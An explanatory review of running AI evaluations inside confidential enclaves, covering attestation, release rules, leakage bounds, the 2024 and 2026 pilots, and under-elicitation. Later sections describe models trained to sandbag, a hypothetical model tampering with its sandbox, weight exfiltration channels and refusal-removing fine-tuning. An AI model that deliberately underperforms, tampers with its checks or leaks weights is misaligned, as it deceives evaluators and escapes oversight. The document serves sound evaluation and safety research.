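# Fine-tuning, agent tests and red-teaming of AI models inside confidential enclaves

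## What is an enclave evaluation, and what does it keep secret?

An enclave evaluation is a test of an AI model inside sealed computing hardware. An outside evaluator runs the test without seeing the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up the model), and the company that owns the model does not see the test.

Without such hardware, one side has to take a risk. Either the evaluator sends its questions through the model owner's interface, which gives the owner the whole test in plain text, or the owner hands over the weights, which gives the evaluator a copy of the product. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as the choice that high-stakes outside evaluations have faced until now. A double-blind evaluation keeps the test secret from the model owner and the weights secret from the evaluator.

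Model owners may want to keep weights secret because they are expensive to produce and, for a capable model, dangerous in the wrong hands. They may also want to hide the architecture, training methods and details of safety measures, according to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Evaluators worry mostly about contamination, because once test questions get into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. Spreading questions on subjects such as cyberattacks can also be hazardous. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of 31 models. They also grant that contracts and no-logging promises have long kept outside test prompts confidential, so the case for enclaves rests more on the wish to stop depending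 on promises than on known breaches.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using four sets. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if either P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is non-empty, and a mutual privacy problem exists if both are. The hope is that an enclave can compute on the private information in both overlaps without either party seeing the other's.

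### Encrypted memory and attestation

An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In cloud services, it is now often a whole virtual machine. When the enclave starts, the processor creates an encryption key, holds it in hardware, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it only when the enclave reads it back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets encrypted data.

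Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so the protection has to cover them too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this works on chips with native support, such as NVIDIA's H100. The enclave on the main processor encrypts weights and prompts before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own private memory. The GPU also switches off its debugging and measuring features during the computation, since an outsider could otherwise use them to observe it.

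Encryption alone doesn't show which program is running inside the enclave. That program could copy everything it receives to an outside server. Attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the enclave has loaded, is meant to rule this out.

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
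2. The chip collects the hashes in a report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, so that anyone who encrypts a message with that key reaches this enclave and no other.
3. Each party checks the report for itself. The signature has to lead back to the manufacturer's certificate. The report has to include a random number that the party has just supplied, which rules out an old report replayed. And the hashes have to match those of the software that the party has agreed to.
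4. Only then do the parties send their secrets. The weights can sit in ordinary storage in encrypted form; the model owner's key service verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The evaluator delivers the test through an encrypted channel tied to the same report.

A matching hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know what software it represents. Trask and colleagues therefore want reproducible builds, meaning that anyone can compile the public source code and get a bit-for-bit identical file with the same hash. Their own pilot fell short because the individual builds of Google's enclave operating system were not independently reproducible, and because Google, which owned the model, also ran the services that signed and verified the attestation report.

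An attacker can also exploit code or data that no hash covers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. Its first lesson is never to trust data outside the measurement. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly warns that the host can add memory pages after startup that the attestation does not reflect. It adds that no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines at that date let a customer audit the full chain.

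Both parties must also trust the chip maker, because anyone with its signing keys could forge a report for an enclave that does not exist.

Enclaves protect less well against the machine's operator than the marketing suggests. ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and notes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they claim to resist. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to use dedicated hardware or an operator they trust. Who runs the computers therefore matters a good deal for an evaluation. When the model owner is also the cloud company, the evaluator's secret test runs on machines controlled by the party it is supposed to be hidden from. The enclave still blocks casual inspection and accidental logging, which are the main contamination risks, but it can't be relied on to stop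 a determined attack by the host.

### When both sides bring secret code

Encrypted memory and attestation protect an enclave's users from its operator, but a double-blind evaluation also has to protect the two users from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a textbook puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their balances. The millionaires could start an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Once both have read the program and checked the attestation, each can safely enter a number.

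This arrangement doesn't work for model testing, because the programs are secret too. The owner's inference code (the code that runs the model) reveals the architecture, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what the evaluator is testing for. If neither side is allowed to read the other's code, the owner can't know whether the scoring code will copy out the weights, and the evaluator can't know whether the inference code will copy out the questions.

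The proposed solution combines mutual approval with an allow-list. However original a model is, its inference code is built from basic operations, such as adding arrays and multiplying matrices, that come from public libraries like PyTorch and cannot open a network connection. The owner can therefore show most of the code and redact the sensitive parts, while software in the enclave checks that the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can redact its own code under the same restriction.

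One party starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other privilege. Each side can supply a mock version of its secret (a fake model or a few fake questions) so that the other can write code that works with it. Both then upload their real assets and their partly redacted code. Each reviews what the other has submitted, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved.

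Google's pilot did not fully implement the allow-list. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, relied on proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them with public ones would take too much work, so some of the code was neither inspected nor covered by the list. The evaluator, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), knew of this and accepted it. Nobody has yet shown the full scheme for hidden code working on a proprietary model of this class.

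An allow-list, however well engineered, also cannot prevent leaks through the evaluation's result. It stops hidden code from opening its own channel, but the result is a channel that every evaluation leaves open on purpose. Scoring code that never touches the network could still write part of the weights into the "score".

### The release rule

The parties therefore need a release rule, an agreement on what may leave the enclave, in what form and to whom. A strict rule might release only a single number, while a loose one might release whole transcripts of what the model was asked, what it wrote and which tools it used. In the basic design of Trask and colleagues, the evaluator receives aggregate scores, but in the actual run AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind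 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software for submitting and approving code. An earlier and much smaller pilot, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, built such a rule into the software. Every piece of evaluation code came with policies on its inputs, its outputs and the conditions of its run, and only the researcher who had started the job received the result.

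How strict the rule can be depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. A benchmark score needs very little to leave. An assessment of dangerous capabilities is after the most that a model can do, and getting a model to show that is known as elicitation. Four activities are at issue here:

- fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples;
- agent tests, in which the model gets tools and works through a task over many turns;
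- human red-teaming, in which people probe the model in conversation and change course according to what it answers;
- repeated revision, in which the evaluator reads the failures, repairs the prompts or the tools and runs the test again.

Evaluators with this aim may also ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Bucknall and colleagues note that owners have their own reasons to restrict access to it. The pilots so far ran fixed sets of prompts or measured the overhead of reading a model's internals. All four activities require more exchange between the evaluator and the model than a fixed test does. For example, an evaluator who sees only "12% correct" cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or kept getting the answer format wrong.

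### How much can leak out as text

An owner will want to know what it risks by letting transcripts out. For the weights themselves, the risk has a ceiling that takes a few lines to compute. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, one token can carry at most log₂(200,000) bits:

log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits per token

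1,000,000 tokens × 17.6 bits ≈ 17.6 million bits ≈ 2.2 MB

744 billion parameters × 1 byte = 744 GB

The last line uses the size of GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters that *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports running in an enclave. At one byte per parameter, the file is some 338,000 times the most data a million tokens could carry. Smuggling it out as text would take about 338 billion tokens, even if every token carried as much stolen data as possible. Real prose carries far less than that maximum, because each word is largely predictable from the words before it.

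A thief could compress the weights before sending them out. Brown and Mazeika estimate in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* that weights can be compressed up to 16-fold with little loss, which would still leave 46.5 GB, or about 21 billion tokens. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes the general argument that weights are unusually large files and a cap on uploads is relatively simple to enforce. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a commercial service cannot set its cap below the amount of data it has to send its customers. An evaluation has no customers to serve, so its cap can be very low.

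The byte limit protects only large secrets. A 256-bit decryption key fits into 15 tokens, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage needs only that key to read them. The evaluator's secret test is also small. A thousand questions of 100 tokens each come to about 220 kB, so a text channel back to the model owner could carry the whole test many times over. The byte limit therefore protects the owner much more than the evaluator, who has to rely on the rule about who receives the output.

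The bound also doesn't cover imitation. An attacker can train another model on the first one's answers (distillation) without ever touching the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this as separate from weight theft for that reason. It is unclear how much ability a few bits can transfer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) let a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. On problems that only the stronger model had solved, the small model then got 23% to 72% right on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But when the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the benchmarks and better on two, so most of the improvement came from the extra thinking. The largest gain from the strong model's answers was about nine percentage points, in geometry.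 Full transcripts are much richer training material than ten bits, and counting bytes will not prevent imitation, so an owner who worries about it has to limit what the evaluator may do with the transcripts.

Far more data leaves the enclave when evaluators export more than text. They often want log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and two bytes per number, that is 400 kB for each token written, so a million tokens produce 400 GB, more than half the size of the model file. Evaluators may also export activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. A single layer that passes on 6,000 numbers yields 12 kB per token, over 5,000 times what the token itself can carry. A log that contains only these numbers is not a copy of the weights, but it can reveal details of the architecture, as Bucknall and colleagues point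 out for log-probabilities. Hidden code could also use a stream that size to send out the weights.

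## What has been run inside an enclave so far?

In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed an enclave evaluation with staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Neither side used anything secret. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released openly in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential tests.

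Trask and colleagues report that each organisation in this pilot set up a small server cluster holding its stand-in asset and a made-up copy with the same structure. The enclave ran on a third machine, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. Before anything could run, the organisations had to change their firewall rules and approve the connections between the machines. A researcher then looked at the made-up copies, wrote evaluation code that worked on them and submitted it. Staff on both sides read the code, could check the attestation, and signed. The enclave fetched the assets over encrypted channels, ran the code, sent the output to the researcher and shut down. All of this took 28 minutes, most of it spent getting agreement.

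The team ran the pilot to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation over material they would not show each other. It therefore judged the pilot by trust, ease of use and the time spent on approvals, and gave little weight to the test result.

The rehearsal didn't test the hardest part of a double-blind evaluation, though, which is handling two parties who keep their programs secret from each other. Both sides could read all the code, and GPT-2's architecture was fully visible. The team left that problem for later, along with the risk that, when a large model is spread over many GPU enclaves, the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary details.

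### Proving which model was tested

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent a company from passing an audit with one model and then selling another. In its design, an enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed statement in a public log, linking a hash of the model and a hash of the audit to the score. When a customer later uses the model in a second enclave, software compares the loaded weights with the hash in the log and stops if they differ. The customer learns which audit the model went through without seeing the audit questions or the weights.

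The prototype used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, and ran the model on CPUs alone. Because memory was tight, the team chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), summarisation and toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on CPUs without an enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

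| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The first figure compares the enclave ($5.80) with the same number of cores outside one ($2.61). Most of that difference arises because the team had to rent an eight-core machine from Amazon to give the enclave four cores. The cores inside the enclave were only about 10% slower than those outside.

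Going by the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares a plain processor without an enclave to the GPU ($2.61 divided by $0.12).

Neither ratio is much of a guide to the overhead of testing a large model, which would need an enclave that includes GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead with GPUs could be as low as fivefold. The 2024 and 2026 pilot reports both cite NVIDIA's figure of a slowdown of less than 5%. None of the three teams measured the overhead of a GPU enclave in its own trial.

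Speed limited the prototype more than price did. At 1.84 tokens per second, it takes more than six days to get through a million tokens, compared with about 83 minutes on the GPU. The prototype is fast enough for a benchmark with short answers, but too slow for an agent that writes long chains of reasoning and calls tools hundreds of times.

The compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points below the uncompressed one on the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to lower precision and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in). An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities who can fit only a compressed copy into the enclave may therefore underestimate the original model. Formatting problems also lowered the enclave score, which rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when the team left out answers that its scoring program could not parse. The audit protocol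 releases only one aggregate result, so an auditor would not learn of these problems unless the audit code counted unreadable answers separately.

The model and the benchmarks were public, so the trial tested the mechanism without asking any company or auditor to rely on it.

### The 2026 double-blind pilots

On 27 August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its proprietary models in an enclave. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. AVERI tested it first, using prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) then tested it with its own prompts, according to OpenMined.

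The MLCommons prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers, and no model had ever processed them. Their topics included chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts' suppliers had worked under non-disclosure agreements. Even the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards, which included AVERI representatives, did not have broad access to the prompts. The Singapore set focused on eliciting content that is harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues give almost no other details of the Singapore run in their technical report, so most of what is known about the pilots concerns AVERI's.

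The enclave ran on a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The software consisted of PySyft, NVIDIA's attestation tools and the libraries that Google uses to run Gemini. The uncompressed weights streamed into the enclave during start-up. Google's model server then took requests through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using the network.

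Trask and colleagues set out the procedure for such an evaluation in seven steps:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and inference code, the evaluator gathers the test items and evaluation code, and both confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them launches the enclave with a suitable operating system, drivers and PySyft.
3. Each opens a Python session and asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
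4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions. Where the model has a standard interface, it is enough to name it.
5. Both upload their assets and their code, with redactions where they want them.
6. Each downloads the other's redacted code. A tool called syft-restrict vouches that the hidden parts call only functions on the allow-list. Each party then approves the run or refuses it.
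7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one party or both, as they chose when they submitted it.

For the third step, Trask and colleagues give Google Colab as an example of where to open the Python session. Prompts loaded into a Colab session would be readable on Google's servers before PySyft encrypted them, so an evaluator testing a Google model would do better to use its own computer. There is no record of where AVERI opened its session.

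AVERI's own staff judged the decrypted answers, so the grading seems to have taken place outside the enclave. This made the pilot easier than the full design. When people grade the answers elsewhere, no secret scoring program has to run beside the weights, and the owner doesn't have to worry about what such a program might copy.

It also means Google accepted a fairly loose release rule, under which the evaluator received the model's complete answers. That is encouraging for tests that depend on reading transcripts. But Google already sells access to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so any customer can collect its answers. The same rule would be riskier for the owner of an unreleased model, or of a helpful-only model that gives detailed answers to dangerous questions.

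### How much each side entrusted to the enclave

In the pilots, a company put the weights of a commercial model into an enclave with another organisation's unpublished test, and the evaluation went ahead. Nobody had done this in 2024, when Trask and colleagues were still listing the security features organisations would want before risking real assets.

However, AVERI and MLCommons took on more risk than Google. Google's weights stayed in its own cloud, and the company mainly had to accept that an outsider would receive output from a machine its staff could not inspect. AVERI and MLCommons sent unpublished prompts to Google's machines, so they relied heavily on the enclave's protections, and the gaps that Trask and colleagues acknowledge were all on Google's side.

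The allow-list did not cover Gemini's proprietary functions, so AVERI had to trust that Google had not written anything into them that would copy the prompts. The model server received requests through a local socket and did not need a network connection for this, which is somewhat reassuring but does not rule out other ways the prompts could have leaked.

The enclave's operating system came from Confidential Space, a Google service. Its source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. They still cannot reproduce individual builds, because each one takes private signing keys as an input.

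Attestation was more independent in the 2024 rehearsal than in 2026, because Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services and neither company owned the model or the test. In 2026, attestation relied on Google's own services.

A future pilot could remove much of this dependence by moving the enclave to a cloud that the model owner does not control, but the owner would then have to let its weights leave its own infrastructure.

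Schnabl and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers and let readers decide which attestation they believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, since someone would have to forge all the reports to fool everyone. But it also weakens secrecy, because each additional platform holds the weights and the test, and a flaw in any platform would expose both.

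The technical report on the pilots contains no benchmark scores or prompt counts, and it gives the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one passage and 1.4 in another. None of this undermines the claim that the arrangement worked, but readers cannot learn from the report how Gemini performed or whether it behaved the same way inside the enclave as outside. As a control, the evaluator could send the same public prompts to the model in the enclave and to the ordinary commercial version, and compare the answers. Schnabl and colleagues made a similar comparison across their four machines, which revealed the effect of the compressed model.

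### Fixed prompts on a single machine

AVERI's test was narrower than an assessment of dangerous capabilities. AILuminate checks whether a model gives a harmful answer when someone asks for one. A model that refused every request would do well on it, even if it had dangerous capabilities that could be used once its refusals were trained away. The Singapore prompts, which also targeted harmful content, appear to have the same limitation.

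In all of these trials, the evaluators prepared the prompts beforehand and collected the answers. Nobody reports fine-tuning the model, giving it tools or changing the next question in response to the last answer. The 2024 team deliberately limited itself to inference. It argued that other kinds of evaluation would be easy to add, and gave Inspect, UK AISI's framework for building tests, as an example. They may be easy to program, but the model owner might not approve what they need to take out of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest that the preparation step in which they compressed the model could include fine-tuning, but leave this for future work.

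Trask and colleagues speculate about harder tests only once in the 2026 report. They imagine evaluating a highly advanced model for cyber capabilities and suggest that if it tampered with its weights, its test program or its sandbox (the isolated computer in which it acts), the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. Attestation alone probably would not do this, because the enclave hashes each layer of software only while it loads, and a later change in memory would not alter those hashes. Stopping the model as it tampered would take additional software that keeps measuring the running system, and Trask and colleagues do not describe any.

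The pilots also used little hardware. A single 80 GB GPU cannot hold the largest current models, which have to be spread over many chips and often several machines. Trask and colleagues say their next milestone is to use clusters of enclaves and to hide a model's architecture from the evaluator. McCann-Sayles and Verma ran a much larger model, GLM-5.1, in an enclave, but they were measuring overhead and did not use a confidential test. MLCommons has also used Google's enclave service to evaluate encrypted medical-imaging models through its MedPerf platform, which is a precedent for using the service but not for testing language models.

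The next public account of the pilots should come in November 2026, at an event planned by OpenMined and Pour Demain Europe, a Brussels-based organisation. The advance programme lists a talk by Koen van der Veen, an engineering manager at OpenMined, on how the double-blind evaluation was built and how to verify what runs inside the enclave. Alejandro Tlaie, who leads OpenMined's work on AI audits, will give the keynote on research he did at Pour Demain into audits that go deeper than a model's inputs and outputs. According to the programme, there will also be public measurements of the cost of sealing a very large model in secure hardware. The programme does not announce a test with fine-tuning, tools or live dialogue. It describes a European pilot between an evaluator, a governance partner and a frontier lab as the natural next step.

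## How much ability do prompt-only tests miss?

The pilots used only fixed prompts. If a model passes a dangerous-capability test of this kind, the evaluator knows that it has the ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a different prompt, a tool, more working time or a little extra training might have changed the result. When a test fails to bring out an ability that the model has, evaluators call this under-elicitation.

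Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability itself, as a translation request with a dictionary attached would. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model possesses an ability, but to show that it doesn't, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁶ such strings.

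The same point can be put as an inequality. Let S(e) be the model's score under a way of eliciting it, e. Let T be the ways that the evaluator tried and A the ways open to an attacker. If everything in T is also in A, then

max S(e) over T ≤ max S(e) over A

The left side is the test result, and the right side is the ability the attacker could get from the model. The test result is therefore a lower bound, except that the best of many noisy attempts can overstate a model's ability by luck. The gap between the two sides depends on the attacker. Someone who can only type prompts has a smaller A than someone who holds the weights.

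A failed test can be hard to interpret. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network for testing attacks on industrial control equipment. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network.

### Abilities that someone has hidden

To find out how much an elicitation method misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues produced such models by hiding an ability behind a password. They took a capable model and trained it on two kinds of example:

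- a question without the password, paired with a weak model's answer;
- the same kind of question with the password, paired with a strong model's answer.

The finished model performs badly unless the prompt contains the password. An experimenter can then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the model's score with its score when the password is given.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU's multiple-choice questions, with models of about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Training on one locked ability also tended to unlock others, even those locked with a different password.

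When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but did not regain its own full ability, however many examples it got. Without good demonstrations, the team could still often recover the ability through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens those that score well. This requires someone who can recognise a good answer, and a model that produces one often enough to be rewarded.

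These experimenters knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested investigators who didn't have that advantage. A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test, either on its own or because someone trained it to. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team had to find out which. The second team had the models' weights and a small, trusted model for comparison. It got 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine internals, then 80 more in which it could also train the models.

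The builders trained both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. They also gave two of the honest models, Baobab and Maple, odd habits unrelated to ability. The third honest model, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger. The table gives the investigators' overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

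| Model | What the builders had made | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, padded small model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the investigators wrongly flagged all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit for deployment. In the second, they still wrongly flagged two. Their percentages are probably exaggerated, because to win they had to give a sandbagger at least 90% and an honest model at most 50%. The test included too few models to estimate a general error rate.

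Prompting did poorly at recovering hidden performance. The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and Cedar gained less from them than the honest Yew did. Methods that used the models' internals gave mixed results. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, correctly pointed to deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and did not work on Oak. After the game, the researchers added random noise to the weights, which raised Cedar's score by up to a quarter on two of its tasks. Similar gains sometimes appeared when Cedar was already unlocked, so the gains were weak evidence of sandbagging.

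Training on a single correct demonstration of the tested task recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers. The researchers established this for Oak only after the game, because Oak sandbagged only on tasks that involve tools and the investigators had run out of time to train on those. Demonstrations from other tasks helped with Cedar but hardly at all with Oak. An evaluator who suspects narrow sandbagging therefore needs a correct solution to the same kind of task as in the test, and such a solution may not be available for an open-ended research problem.

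Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden ability and usually lowered their scores. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag, even though it avoids the more common problem of open refusals.

A password lock may also be easier to break than sandbagging that a model devises itself. Such a model could recognise when it was in training and perform well only then, or it could avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning had none to reward. Taylor and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not test them.

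### Knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Che and colleagues tested eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology across 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They then tried to restore the knowledge with eleven attacks.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. In one, people wrote the prompts, one used another model to refine them, and three searched for effective strings of tokens. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Some of the fine-tuning changed all the weights, and some trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model while the original ones stay fixed.

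The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio for the original model and four of the eight methods. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
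| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who only asked the questions would have concluded that the models knew almost no hazardous biology. For most methods, even the best prompt attack recovered much less of this knowledge than tampering did. TAR resisted tampering much better, but its models could barely write fluent text.

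Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 gradient steps (single updates of the weights) and at most 128 examples. The attacks recovered more than 30 percentage points against every method that had left the model generally usable. Against six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples recovered more than 25 points.

A test limited to prepared prompts would probably do worse than the attacks in the table's prompt column, because two of those five attacks use gradients, which an evaluator can compute only with access to the weights, and a third repeatedly rewrites a prompt after seeing the model's answers.

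Tampering can also help estimate the risk from prompts nobody has thought of yet. The better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using an adapter and one changing all the weights, did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Compared with a private attack from UK AISI, which most of the researchers had not seen, it did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve, at least for versions of this one small model. Larger models may behave differently.

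### Training a model for the worst case

OpenAI carried out a much more expensive test before it released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI argues that a rigorous assessment has to include the modifications malicious users could feasibly make to the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how they acted as the attacker.

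The team assumed someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars for GPU time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. In training, the biology version used a web browser and specialist datasets, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors.

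On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A prompt-only test of the released model would have missed this ability. The trained version still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved very little. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises where the solver has to find a hidden string. On harder, professional-level challenges that the team had held back from training, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that require a chain of attacks, every version of the model scored 0% unless it received hints.

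Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. In the cyber tests, the original model never refused, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing did not help much either, because the trained model did not try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses in general agent skills, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too soon, and extensive earlier training had already worked on those skills.

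An evaluator might therefore recover a good part of the missing performance without fine-tuning if the model owner supplied a helpful-only version and the enclave provided a browser. That would not deal with sandbagging, and browsing from inside an enclave raises its own problems.

The trained model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to release the model it was judging, but SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, helped run some of the biology tests and found the model roughly level with OpenAI's o3. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. Their result sets a higher minimum estimate of the model's ability than prompting alone would, but a better-equipped attacker might still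 get more out of the model.

### More tokens and more attempts

Evaluators can also miss an ability by stopping a test too early. Most tests limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a model that reaches the limit fails whether or not it was close to a solution.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving six recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger compute budgets than usual on five benchmarks. All the models used the same scaffold, the program that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. When a conversation grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

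| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

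A larger budget doesn't help on every benchmark. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already generous, and on HealthBench the models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The two large gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath set contained only twelve problems.

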